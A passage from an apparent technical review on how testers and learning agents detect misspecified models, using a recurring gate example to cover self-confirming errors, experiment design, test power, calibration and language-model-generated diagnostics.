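| Above 90 percent | Almost never exploited, even when there was no risk |

Xu and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that safety depends more on what an agent can believe than on the true risk. The first prompt told the model that it rarely updates its belief, even after failures, so the experiment mostly shows that language models follow such instructions. In the first experiment, the researchers assumed that the models already confused approval with agreement. They never measured beliefs in either experiment, for example by asking the models for probabilities and checking whether these predicted their choices. The results support claims about behaviour in these two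 games, but only weakly support claims about a world model that training produced.

The optimistic and pessimistic agents also differ in how easily a tester could detect their faults. If the optimistic agent puts the risk of capture below 10 percent, it gives two captures in a row a probability of less than 1 in 100, so its own record would soon expose the error. The pessimistic agent never exploits the flaw, so its record contains no evidence about the risk. Xu and colleagues recommend building in this kind of pessimism, which may be a sensible precaution, but doing so deliberately creates a fault that the agent's own data can't reveal.

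### Which wrong models survive comparison with rivals

An agent might escape a wrong model by comparing it with others. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that acts on one model while considering a rival. The agent switches to the rival when the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the current model's exceeds a set threshold.

Ba proved that a wrong model can survive against any rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model would settle into with positive probability. The agent's initial beliefs must also be concentrated near that equilibrium; otherwise, some rival is certain to displace the model.

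In one of Ba's applications, an extremely pessimistic investor stays out of the stock market and never sees the returns that would prove the pessimism wrong, while an extremely optimistic investor trades, loses money and learns from the losses.

Evidence for the persistent model passes 20 to 1 after about 36 steps at the original gate, but would take about 550 million looks to reach that ratio at the rarely seen gate. Ba's theorem requires an exact fit, so the independent model would lose eventually, but no real agent would wait that long.

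Detection also depends on which rival models the agent considers. Ba showed that a model able to survive all rivals with similar predictions can survive every rival, because mixing a little of the truth into a wrong model always produces a similar rival that fits better. But that mixture may have a different mathematical form, so an agent that considers only rivals of the same form can keep a wrong model much more easily. For example, a monopolist might compare a straight demand line only with other straight lines.

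An agent that considers an unlimited number of rival models may abandon even the true model for one that happens to fit the noise. Ba's remedy is to limit the number of rivals and raise the switching threshold to match. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the paper, adds that simple wrong models with firmly held beliefs can persist better than complex correct ones.

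Rewards can also determine which models survive. In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. A model that fits the data better can still die out if it leads to worse actions. Some wrong models lead to the best action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who thinks the marginal tax rate is constant when it rises with income. The worker still estimates the average marginal rate correctly at the chosen level of effort and works the right amount. In strategic settings, a false belief can be an advantage. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) gives conditions under which a wrong model can displace a correct one only if its holders still have something to infer from data.

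Fudenberg and Lanzani also ask when a population would resist dropping an assumption such as independence. At the rarely seen gate, an agent that dropped it might do no better at first. After 1,000 looks, the correlation between consecutive steps could still be anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.75. If the agent had no reason to favour either sign and cared only about the next reward, it would keep waiting. But if it planned ahead, its broader hypothesis class would give exploration a value it didn't have before, because a few trips could lead to better decisions later.

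An agent may also discard the evidence that would expose its fault. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, assume that people ignore information that their theory treats as unimportant, and discover an error only when what they do notice makes the theory implausible. To estimate p, the original gate agent needs only the number of looks and how many times the gate was open. If it saved only those totals, nobody could count the switches or use its 101 looks to test independence. Overseers should therefore store raw, time-stamped observations as well as the agent's summaries.

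### Choosing actions that separate rival models

In 1975, the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a criterion for experiments that discriminate between two models. The tester treats one model as true and chooses the experiment that makes the other model's best fit as bad as possible. Their measure of misfit was the squared difference between predicted responses. Using KL divergence instead, the tester chooses the policy that achieves

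max over σ of [ min over θ of K(σ, θ) ],

with the rival model's predictions in place of the true distribution q. The minimum is there because the agent will refit its model to the new data. An experiment is useful only if the model still fits badly afterward.

At the rarely seen gate, with the persistent model as the rival, three plans for making trips give different results:

| When the agent goes | Best-fitting p on the trips | Divergence per trip (nats) |
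|---|---|---|
| After open looks only | 0.7 | 0 |
| After closed looks only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Equally after both | 0.5 | 0.082 |

Trips after only one kind of look can't reveal the fault on their own, because some value of p fits them exactly. But if a long record of scheduled looks has already fixed p near 0.5, about 47 trips after open looks would be enough to detect the fault with 80 percent power. The agent would expect to lose about 5 on those trips but would gain about 16.

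The same method can separate a causal effect from a correlation. The earlier agent goes when a look shows the gate open and waits when it shows the gate closed. Its record fits both a persistent gate and a gate that tends to open because the agent goes. To separate the two explanations, the agent could go after a closed look. Each such trip provides 0.34 nats of evidence on average, so about nine would favour the right explanation by 20 to 1. Waiting after an open look is equally informative. The agent then forgoes the 0.34 in reward it would have earned, whereas by going after a closed look it loses 0.54 if the gate is persistent.

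If the tester doesn't have two specific explanations in mind, the agent can choose some actions at random. This makes those actions independent of everything that came before them, including variables nobody recorded. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises poor ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so students tend to improve after criticism and get worse after praise, and the instructor concludes that criticism works. If the instructor chose between praise and criticism by coin toss, the estimated effects of both would fall to zero. The instructor's model would still wrongly assume that performance carries over, but it would no longer contain a false causal effect.

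Random actions can be infrequent. If the agent picked one look in a hundred at random and went to the rarely seen gate after it, it would collect 50 pairs in about 5,000 looks.

When new experiments aren't possible, a tester can look for different conditions within existing data. A random split doesn't provide them, because both halves have the same gaps. At the rarely seen gate, the looks in each half would be at least ten steps apart, and both halves would support p = 0.5. The two-region world has the same problem, since collecting more data from one region never helps settle a question about the other. Splitting the data along physical boundaries, as described earlier, can provide different conditions. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues illustrate the same principle with ATLAS and CMS, two Large Hadron Collider experiments that carry out similar analyses independently and keep unpublished results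 from each other.

A natural way for an agent to split its data is by the policy that produced them. If the model is right and both policies produce informative data, the parameters fitted to each part should agree apart from chance. At the rarely seen gate, the best-fitting p is 0.5 when the agent always waits and 0.567 when it goes after every open look. Detecting that difference would take roughly 440 observations under the second policy. Separating the trips from the scheduled looks would require far fewer, since the gate is open on 70 percent of trips.

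### The cost of exploring, and what can replace it

Fifty trips to the gate do little harm, but some actions can destroy equipment or injure people the first time an agent tries them. Before running an experiment, a tester should check whether any likely result would change what the agent does. If the penalty for finding the gate closed were more than about 2.33, going wouldn't be worthwhile even after seeing the gate open, so a tester who suspected only this degree of persistence would have no reason to make the trips.

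The agent's estimate of the danger comes from the model under test. The gate agent expects to lose 0.1 on every trip, but after a closed look the real average loss is 0.54. An agent that explores only where its model predicts little harm can be wrong about the harm there. Overseers should therefore base limits on exploration on something other than the agent's model, such as physical barriers, a cap on total losses or a person who can stop the trial.

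Simulators can replace some real trials. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe closure tests, in which researchers generate artificial data from a known law and check whether their method recovers it. By changing the law, they can also measure how large a deviation the model would absorb undetected. A tester could simulate a persistent gate under the agent's current policy and run the planned test on the results. For the rarely seen gate, the test would reject the agent's model in only about 5 percent of simulated records of 1,000 looks, so a pass on the real record would not be evidence that the model is correct.

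A simulator can't show that the real gate is persistent. If its programmer also assumed that looks are independent, trips in the simulator would seem to confirm the agent's mistaken assumption. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a simulator's own misspecification carries over unnoticed into any analysis that relies on it, and that closure tests are of little use when the underlying process is largely unknown.

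Logs from other agents or human operators can contain real outcomes of actions that this agent avoids. If an operator sometimes went to the gate right after a look, the logs may already contain the pairs. But the tester needs to know why the operator went. Suppose the operator could see a light that usually comes on when the gate is about to open, and went only when the light was on. If the log doesn't record the light, going will seem to open the gate. Logs are most useful when the operator chose at random or recorded everything that influenced the choice, and they contain no outcomes for actions that nobody has tried.

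## Interpreting a rejection or a pass

A tester can misread a result by acting on a rejection when the misfit affects no decision, or by trusting a model because it passed. Both mistakes come from treating the p-value as a measure of how bad the model is. The p-value also depends on the amount of data, so a trivial fault gives a tiny p-value in a long record, and a serious fault may go undetected in a short one.

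### Size and significance

Suppose a gate keeps its state with probability 0.505 and the record contains a million looks. The correlation between successive looks is only 0.01, but that is ten standard errors from zero, so a test would clearly reject independence. The agent is still right to wait, because 0.505 is below its threshold of 0.545 and going after an open look would lose 0.09 on average.

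The formula used for the rarely seen gate also gives the number of looks needed to detect a given persistence. If a gate is open half the time and keeps its state with probability s, successive looks have a correlation of ρ = 2s − 1. An estimate of ρ from n independent looks has a standard error of about 1/√n. The test rejects beyond 1.96 standard errors, and the true ρ has to lie another 0.84 further out for the estimate to pass that point 80 percent of the time. So ρ = 2.80/√n, which gives

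n = 7.84/ρ².

| Chance the gate keeps its state | Correlation | Looks needed | Gain per step from going after open looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 19,600 | none |
| 0.545 | 0.091 | 950 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 196 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 49 | 0.17 |

Detecting the smallest persistence that could change the agent's choice takes about 19 times as many looks as detecting the true one. But a gate exactly at 0.545 offers nothing to gain, so a tester who would act only on a gain of 0.06 per step can stop at about 200 looks. The same reasoning works for other tests:

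1. Find the point at which the fault would change the agent's choice.
2. Decide how far past that point a fault must be before it is worth correcting.
3. Calculate d, the amount by which such a fault would shift the average of the test's statistic, divided by the standard deviation of a single observation. At the gate, d is ρ.
4. Collect about 7.84/d² observations. If the record already exists, calculate which faults it is too short to detect.

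Only observations in which the fault can appear count towards the total, which is why the rarely seen gate needed so many.

An interval is more useful than a p-value. In the gate record, 35 of 50 open looks were followed by another open look, so a 95 percent interval for the chance of staying open runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. The whole interval is above 0.545, so this fault changes the choice. For the gate with a million looks, the interval would be about 0.504 to 0.506, which is entirely below 0.545, so the tester could ignore the fault despite the tiny p-value. If the interval includes 0.545, the tester needs more data.

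The threshold depends on the task, though. If the penalty for finding the gate closed were 1.01 instead of 1.2, a persistence of 0.505 would be just enough to make going the better choice after the agent sees the gate open. Testers should keep a list of the faults they chose to ignore and recheck it when the agent gets a new goal.

### Errors that reverse a choice

*Dual-Frontier* proves that no level of predictive accuracy guarantees the right choice. In its example, one action succeeds 50 percent of the time and another slightly less, say 49 percent, but the model gives the second action 51 percent. An agent that trusts the model picks the wrong action, and this can happen however small the error is. Conversely, a model can be completely wrong about a part of the next state that never affects the reward. A specification test would reject that model almost immediately, even though it gives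 every policy its correct value.

The reversal in the first example costs only one percentage point of success, since the actions were nearly tied. Long plans are more dangerous because errors add up. If no transition probability is off by more than ε, the rewards are right and lie between 0 and R, and a plan has H steps, the predicted return can be off by as much as

R ε H(H − 1)/2.

With R = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.45, and a comparison between two plans can be off by twice as much.

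The paper's answer is to certify particular comparisons instead of whole models. A certificate covers one proposed behaviour and one reference behaviour. The agent adopts the proposal only if

T = S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated advantage under the model, B bounds the model's error about that advantage, and ξ bounds the error from estimating the advantage with a limited number of simulations.

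A simple version works at the gate. In a persistent model fitted to the record, going after an open look is worth 0.34 more than waiting. The estimated chance of the gate staying open could be off by about 0.13 either way, which would change the value of going by 0.28. Subtracting this leaves a certified advantage of 0.06, so the agent can go. With only ten open looks, seven of them followed by another, the uncertainty could change the value of going by 0.62. The agent would then keep its old behaviour because going had not been shown to be better, even though it had not been shown to be harmful either.

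For a more complex agent, the paper sets B high enough to cover a chosen share of the model's errors in past comparisons where the true advantage is known. The guarantee holds only if new comparisons resemble the old ones. It limits the share of all requests that are both accepted and harmful, not the share of accepted requests that are harmful. If the limit is 5 percent and the agent accepts 10 percent of requests, up to half of the accepted requests could be harmful.

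In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, certification cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10 percent to 0.30 percent of 11,520 requests. The evidence needed grew almost exactly with the inverse square of the advantage, as it does in the formula for the gate. In another experiment, a language world model suggested corrections to Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls. The agent's average success on three benchmarks was 63 percent without the suggestions, 51 percent when it accepted all of them, and 92 percent with the paper's rule, compared with 80 percent for the best competing rule. These results come from a preprint still under review, but they are a good reason to ask whether a model is accurate enough for a particular choice.

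### What a pass is worth

A pass is informative only if the test would probably have failed a faulty model. Suppose one assumption in ten is wrong by enough to matter. If a test has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 2.3 percent, and a rejection raises it to 64 percent. With 10 percent power and the same false-alarm rate, a pass lowers the chance of a fault only to 9.5 percent.

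With 101 looks, a correlation test has about a 50% chance of detecting a gate that keeps its state with probability 0.6. So even after a pass, there would still be a good chance that the agent was missing out on 0.06 per step.

*Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016) includes a procedure that makes a pass more useful. The tester chooses an effect small enough to be negligible, sets a high power for detecting it, and calculates the sample size from the two. If the result is not significant, the tester can conclude that any effect is negligible. At the gate, this conclusion would have an error rate of 20 percent with 950 looks and 5 percent with about 1,570.

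The tester has to choose the effect for a power calculation before seeing the result. Some analysts instead calculate the power to detect the effect they observed. That figure is determined by the p-value, so it adds nothing to it, and it is always below about one half when the result isn't significant.

### Why no test detects everything

The statistician David Freedman argued in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) that a test cannot have good power against every possible fault, so the tester has to narrow down the alternatives. In particular, no one can test independence against every form of dependence. *Intro to Misspecification Testing* (2012) describes validating a model as testing it against everything outside it, which would require good power against every possible fault.

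The gate example shows why. If looks are independent and p is 0.5, all 2¹⁰¹ possible records are equally probable, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate rejects 5 percent of them. If the gate instead follows a timetable written in advance, that timetable produces one record with certainty, so the test has no power against 95 percent of the possible timetables. The agent's model would then be wrong by 0.693 nats per step, over eight times its error at the persistent gate. A longer record wouldn't help, because the same argument applies at any length. A tester could detect a timetable that repeats every day, but only by thinking to test for repetition.

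Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, measures the trade-off for tests of whether independent observations follow a stated distribution. He considers faults in unrelated directions, meaning that evidence for one gives no evidence for another. Let K be the size of each fault in standard errors and α the false-alarm rate. For any test, take its power against each fault, subtract α, square the result and add up the squares. The total can't exceed

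α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

Faults that a targeted test would detect 80 percent of the time have K = 2.8, which gives a limit of about 121 when α is 0.05. If there were 10,000 such faults, any single test would have a power of at most 16 percent against at least one of them. More data let the tester find smaller faults, but the same trade-off applies to the smallest faults that can then be detected.

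Actual tests lose power much sooner than this bound requires. A common way to check several features at once is to add up their squared z-scores and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution. If only one feature is wrong, by 2.8 standard errors, the power falls as the tester adds features:

| Features in the test | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 14% |

Adapting the test to the data does not solve this problem. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, reports that no adaptive test is best overall. If a test is designed to maximise its worst-case power over d directions, the smallest fault it can detect grows in proportion to d^(1/4). Covering 16 times as many directions therefore doubles the size of the smallest detectable fault, and restoring the original sensitivity would take about four times as much data.

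General tests are still useful because, given enough data, many of them will detect any fixed fault of the type they cover. But every test is more sensitive to some faults than others, and Janssen advises statisticians to find out which faults their software's tests are most sensitive to and to choose tests using what they know about the problem. Freedman, in *Limits of Econometrics*, thinks researchers should probably report diagnostics more often, but that diagnostics work only when the breakdown in the assumptions is fairly localised. He adds that data can't identify the right model unless strong prior theory limits the possibilities.

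### Running many tests

No single test covers everything, so a tester will usually run several, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as a rejection. The exact switch count at the gate still counts as one, with a p-value of about 1 in 40,000, but the share of open looks followed by another open look no longer does, because its p-value is 0.01.

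The correction requires little extra data relative to the number of tests. To detect the true persistence with 80 percent power, a tester needs 49 looks for a single test, 93 if it is one of 20 tests and 150 if it is one of 1,000. Combining 1,000 tests by adding up their squared z-scores would take about 15 times as much data as a single test. Separate targeted tests are therefore better when the tester expects one or two distinct faults, while the combined test is better when a misfit is spread thinly over many features.

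Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as the switch count and the lag-one autocorrelation do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a better choice for someone screening hundreds of components who can tolerate some false leads. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k. If the tests are independent, on average at most a fraction q of the flagged components are false alarms.

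Tests that nobody counted are harder to correct for. In 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider saw an excess of photon pairs with a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations, which later disappeared, as Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recount. "Local" means that the figure doesn't account for all the other energies at which an excess could have appeared. Similarly, a tester who looks through plots of residuals and tests the strangest pattern has in effect tested every pattern that might have stood out. The tester needs to test that pattern again on data that weren't used to choose it.

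### Rivals that a record cannot exclude

After a pass, the tester can ask which other models would probably have passed too. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) answer this with detection error probabilities in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*. They study an economic decision maker who fears that its model is wrong, and they need to know which errors it can reasonably fear. Economists often assume that people know the true model because they would eventually detect any other. Anderson and colleagues object that this assumes an infinite history of data, when real records are finite.

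To calculate the probability, give the model and a rival equal prior weight and choose whichever makes the record more probable. The detection error probability is

½ P(choose the rival | the model is right) + ½ P(choose the model | the rival is right).

It is 0.5 if the record can't separate the two at all and 0 if it always can. For the independent model of the gate with p = 0.5, the results are:

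| Chance that the rival gate keeps its state | Error with 100 transitions | Error with 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.55 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 16% | below 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2% | effectively 0 |

The exact error is hard to calculate for complicated models, so the paper uses an upper bound. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of the rival minus that of the model, the error is at most ½ E[exp(ℓ/2)], averaged under the model. For the rival with persistence 0.7, the bound is ½ × 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 6 percent, while the actual error is 2 percent.

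Anderson and colleagues' decision maker chooses actions that work well across all the rivals that are hard to detect. If the gate agent had 100 transitions and no sign of a fault, it might take seriously every rival with an error above 15 percent. These include gates that keep their state with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. After an open look, going would then be worth between −0.32 and +0.12, so a cautious agent would wait. The tester would also learn that more looks might show that going is worthwhile, which they could not learn from the pass alone.

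Anderson and colleagues say they made their set-up too simple on purpose. It compares two models at a time, gives them equal prior weight and treats both possible mistakes as equally serious. It also covers only the rival models someone thought to include, so a timetable would be missing from the table unless the tester had added it.

### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

A model can predict everything in the record correctly and still be wrong about what produced it. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* discusses models that infer something unobserved, such as what a person wants, from something observed, such as what the person buys. Suppose a model infers shoppers' tastes from their choice of drinks but has no information about the weather. More people want cold drinks on warm days, and the model has to account for this in some other way. It may attribute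 the change to something else that varies with temperature, assign more uncertainty to everyone's tastes, or underestimate how much people care about the difference between drinks.

All three could predict similar data well but would fail if someone used the inferred tastes to decide what to stock in a different climate. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model has too little data for its complexity. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve may have plenty of data, but fitting another part would give a different line.

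Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including interventions, but acknowledges that it isn't clear how to train for situations that never occur. The gate might tend to stay as it is because its hinge is stiff or because a guard rarely bothers to move it. Both explanations give the same predictions until someone oils the hinge. A pass on the gate record therefore supports the model's forecasts of the gate as it is now, but is no reason to trust its explanation.

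### Tracing a rejection to its source

A sound rejection means that something between the world and the prediction is wrong, but not necessarily the model's structure. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but the cause was faulty timing equipment. In 2014, the BICEP2 team reported a signal of gravitational waves from the early universe, but researchers later attributed the signal to dust in our galaxy. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues use these cases to show that the significance of an anomaly does not establish its cause.

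Three different worlds could produce the gate's 30 switches and roughly even split between open and closed looks:

| Cause | What happens | Chance the gate is open after an open reading | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The gate keeps its state with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| Faulty sensor | The gate is independent, but 40 percent of the time the sensor repeats its last reading | 0.5 | −0.1 |
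| Changed world | The gate is independent, but was open 82 percent of the time in the first half of the record and 18 percent in the second | 0.18 now | −0.8 |

An agent that responded to the rejection by adopting a persistent model would gain in the first world and lose in the other two. The faulty sensor produces readings with the same probabilities as a persistent gate, so no analysis of the readings can separate them. The tester needs either a second sensor or about 47 trips after open readings, which would help because the rewards from trips depend on the real gate. The changed world is easier to recognise because fitting p separately to each half of the record would give very different values, and the correlation would stay near 0.4 at longer lags instead of falling to 0.16 and then 0.06.

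Too little data is another possible cause, and the usual check is to refit on longer records. The extra loss due to learning shrinks as the record grows (see the section on surprise), so an excess loss that levels off is a sign of structural error, except in large networks that may still be learning slowly.

Poor optimisation can also leave an error that more data doesn't remove. The tester can train the model again for longer and from several starting points. If some runs reach a much lower training loss, the original run had not found the best-fitting member of the model class. The tester can also run a closure test, which trains the model on plenty of data from a known member of the class. If training doesn't recover that member, the training method is at fault. If the model relies on a numerical simulation, repeating it with smaller time steps shows whether numerical approximation is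 causing the error.

If these checks find nothing, the tester can enlarge the hypothesis class by relaxing one assumption at a time. For the gate, one version would let the next state depend on the last, another would let p change over time, and a third would let the agent's actions affect the gate. The tester then compares their losses on held-out data. Trying each change separately matters because a flexible enough version of one can imitate another. For instance, a value of p that changes quickly would follow the gate's open and closed stretches and account for much of its persistence. The tester should then rerun the original tests on the version that predicts best, since there may be another fault.

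An agent has other parts that can fail, such as the planner that chooses actions using the model. *Dual-Frontier* defines the contribution of each by asking what would happen if the same planner had a perfect model. The total loss then splits into two parts:

[ best possible return − return with a perfect model ] + [ return with a perfect model − actual return ].

A failure can be the planner's fault or the model's, and the agent's own record may not show which. In the paper's proof, a planner considers only two of three actions. Its model predicts that both will fail, and it always takes the first, which does fail. The third would have succeeded. If the second would have succeeded too, the model is at fault for predicting that it would fail, and if not, the planner is at fault for leaving out the third. The record is the same in both cases because the agent never tries the second action.

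Trying the second action identifies the cause. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in an action the agent had not tried, *Dual-Frontier* identified the cause 50.25 percent of the time from passive records and 100 percent after targeted trials. The model's share of the loss can also be negative, because a wrong model sometimes compensates for a weak planner. Correcting only the model could then make the agent perform worse, so the tester should rerun the whole agent after each repair.

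## Tests the agent can run on itself

An agent could in principle run most of these tests itself, but it needs things that an ordinary learning agent may not have. It has to store each prediction before it sees the outcome, because a prediction recomputed later comes from a model that has already learned from that outcome. It also needs a record of its raw observations in order, experience it hasn't trained on, and enough computing time to simulate records or fit other models.

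All of this takes little compute at the gate, where a program can count the switches in a thousand simulated records almost instantly. But the agent can't easily come up with a statistic or a rival model from outside its own hypothesis class. The order of the looks is irrelevant under every hypothesis in the gate agent's class, so nothing in its model gives it a reason to count switches.

### Why updating never casts doubt on the whole class

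A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain in advance that it will be well calibrated. The same holds for any subset of the forecasts selected using only information available before each outcome.

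Write Y_i for the outcome (1 or 0), f_i for the forecast, and ξ_i for a marker that is 1 if the rule selects forecast i and 0 if it doesn't. If the rule keeps selecting forecasts forever, the forecaster's own prior gives probability 1 to

Σ ξ_i (Y_i − f_i) / Σ ξ_i → 0.

Under the forecaster's own model, each error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so the errors average out in the long run.

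One of Dawid's examples is almost the same as the gate. A forecaster assumes independent trials, starts from a uniform prior, and after r ones in n trials gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will be a 1. Its forecasts are well calibrated overall for almost any process with a stable long-run frequency. But if the process is a Markov chain, the forecasts will generally be miscalibrated on the trials that follow a 1. In the gate record, after the agent sees the gate open, it gives an average probability of about 0.5 that the gate will be open at the next look, but the gate is open 70 percent of the time.

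The agent could calculate this gap and still not respond to it. Every model in its class implies that the gap is a coincidence, so its next forecast is 52/103 either way. Raising the forecast to 0.7 after open looks would be what Dawid calls incoherent, meaning that the agent's probabilities would violate the laws of probability.

Dawid took this as a reason to doubt that coherence is always the right standard. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so a rational one should give that possibility some weight. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of an outside system, and revise or replace them when they fail. He acknowledged that nothing guarantees the revised forecasts will be better.

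In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is only a mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no others is coherent. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and asked what finite sequence should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration. Dawid answered that the forecaster should be persuaded if an event chosen in advance occurs after their model gave it a probability near zero. At the gate, 30 or fewer switches would be such an event.

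Dawid left open whether some prior could take account of its own calibration record and remain coherent. Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), describes a rule that defeats any forecaster: the event happens when, and only when, its forecast is below one half. Against the gate agent, this rule makes the gate alternate between open and closed. The agent's forecast is exactly 0.5 before every closed look and slightly lower before every open one. An agent that could represent alternation would soon predict it, but the rule would then produce a different sequence.

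Belot proves that failures of calibration are typical in a topological sense, which doesn't mean they are probable, and says the result needn't trouble a pragmatic statistician. The more limited practical lesson is that a Bayesian agent's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that its model is right, because an agent with a wrong model has the same confidence.

### Checking as a step outside updating

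Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, accept this limit and assign the checking to someone other than the agent. They borrow the economic idea of a principal who relies on an agent but can't fully trust it. In their version, the agent is a program that can only update its prior. The principal is a statistician who knows the model is probably wrong and runs posterior predictive checks on the fitted model.

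This step doesn't require a rival model. Physicists knew by about 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. In an example from Gelman's research, a model of American voting assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that the model didn't fit. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

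Gelman and Shalizi argue that adding "none of the above" to a prior is no small fix, because that hypothesis has to give the data a probability. They are replying to the many Bayesians who object that a good prior should already include every serious alternative, and that "none of the above" can cover the rest. At the gate, the result depends entirely on how someone specifies this extra hypothesis. If it treats all records of 101 looks as equally probable, the data favor it over the agent's class by about 8 to 1. But it then predicts 0.5 forever, which is no improvement, and it would do equally well on a record with 51 open looks and no persistence. If it contains persistent chains with unknown probabilities, the data favor it by nearly 800 to 1 and it improves the agent's choices, but only because someone thought of persistence.

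External checking therefore solves the logical problem, but someone still has to choose the statistic. When an agent works without supervision, another part of the system has to act as the principal and make that choice.

### Making structure learnable

The alternative is to give the agent a model class large enough that it probably contains the right structure. Updating can then detect the misspecification, as it did when the gate agent's ensemble included the persistent model.

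A large class needs more data. A chain whose predictions depend on the last k looks has 2ᵏ probabilities to estimate, one for each possible history. For k = 10, there are 1,024 histories, and the gate record can contain at most 91 of them. For all the others, a uniform prior would still predict 0.5. Spreading the prior over chains with different memory lengths, as Ramdas and colleagues do, reduces the data needed because chains with short memories can get the most weight early. But it also favours the kinds of structure that the designer expected to be simple.

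Longer memory also requires more computation. A planner using the ten-look model must consider 1,024 situations instead of one, and also tracking the time of day or another agent's position multiplies that number again. Nonparametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, avoid a fixed limit on memory, but someone must still choose their inputs and prior. If the gate depends on a guard the agent can't observe, remembering more looks may help somewhat, but it won't reveal what the guard is about to do.

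Dawid's theorem also applies to the larger class. An agent that remembers ten looks is as certain of its calibration as the original agent, and would be just as unresponsive to a fault outside its class. It seems better to combine a class broad enough to learn the common kinds of structure with outside checks that show where the class needs to be expanded.

### Language models that propose the statistics

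Language models may be able to supply the missing statistic, since they know about many ways in which models fail. The system that Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, developed works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model, but not the data.
2. It writes short programs, each of which calculates one statistic that might reveal a fault.
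3. The system runs a posterior predictive check with each statistic, which gives a p-value.
4. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of statistics.
5. The language model describes each significant discrepancy in words, for whoever will revise the model.

In most of the experiments, the language model proposed 24 statistics per dataset. The correction matters because a language model can produce plausible criticisms of any model, even a correct one.

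Li and colleagues showed this with a model of household radon that left out which floor the measurement came from. They added two irrelevant variables, county and soil, to the data. CriticAL kept five of its 20 criticisms as significant, and four of those five correctly identified the missing floor variable. A language model that only read the data and the predictions gave generic advice, and revisions based on it often added every available variable.

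In a second experiment, the researchers paired datasets with correct models and with deliberately weakened ones, such as a Gaussian model for heavy-tailed data. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, CriticAL detected more faults than tests using only the mean and variance. For heavy-tailed data, for example, it proposed kurtosis.

On real datasets, another language model also used CriticAL's criticisms to revise models written by experts, and the revision predicted better by more than two standard errors in 82 percent of cases. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the best of several revisions for each dataset. Compared with revisions by a language model that saw only the original model's code, revisions based on CriticAL's criticisms were better by the same margin 53 percent of the time and worse 29 percent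 of the time. CriticAL never saw the data or predictions, so it missed some obvious problems, such as a model predicting negative values for a quantity that can't be negative.

### Faulty programs written by language models

A language model that writes its own statistical model may need such checks even more. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied probabilistic programs, which describe how data might arise and let software infer the unknown quantities. They planted 14 types of fault in models from ten families, producing 200 test cases that all ran without errors. One program used a distribution that was too narrow for the counts it described, and another ignored correlation over time.

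The study used four kinds of diagnostic. Predictive checks compared the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros in the observed data with those in simulated data. Sampler diagnostics checked for signs that the inference software had failed. Held-out prediction measured log loss on new data. Simulation-based calibration draws a parameter from the model's prior, simulates data from it, fits the model to those data, and finds where the original parameter ranks among draws from the posterior. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be uniformly distributed.

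| Diagnostics | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (the program runs and returns valid numbers) | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| All of these except unit tests | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search over standard models | 78% | 2% |
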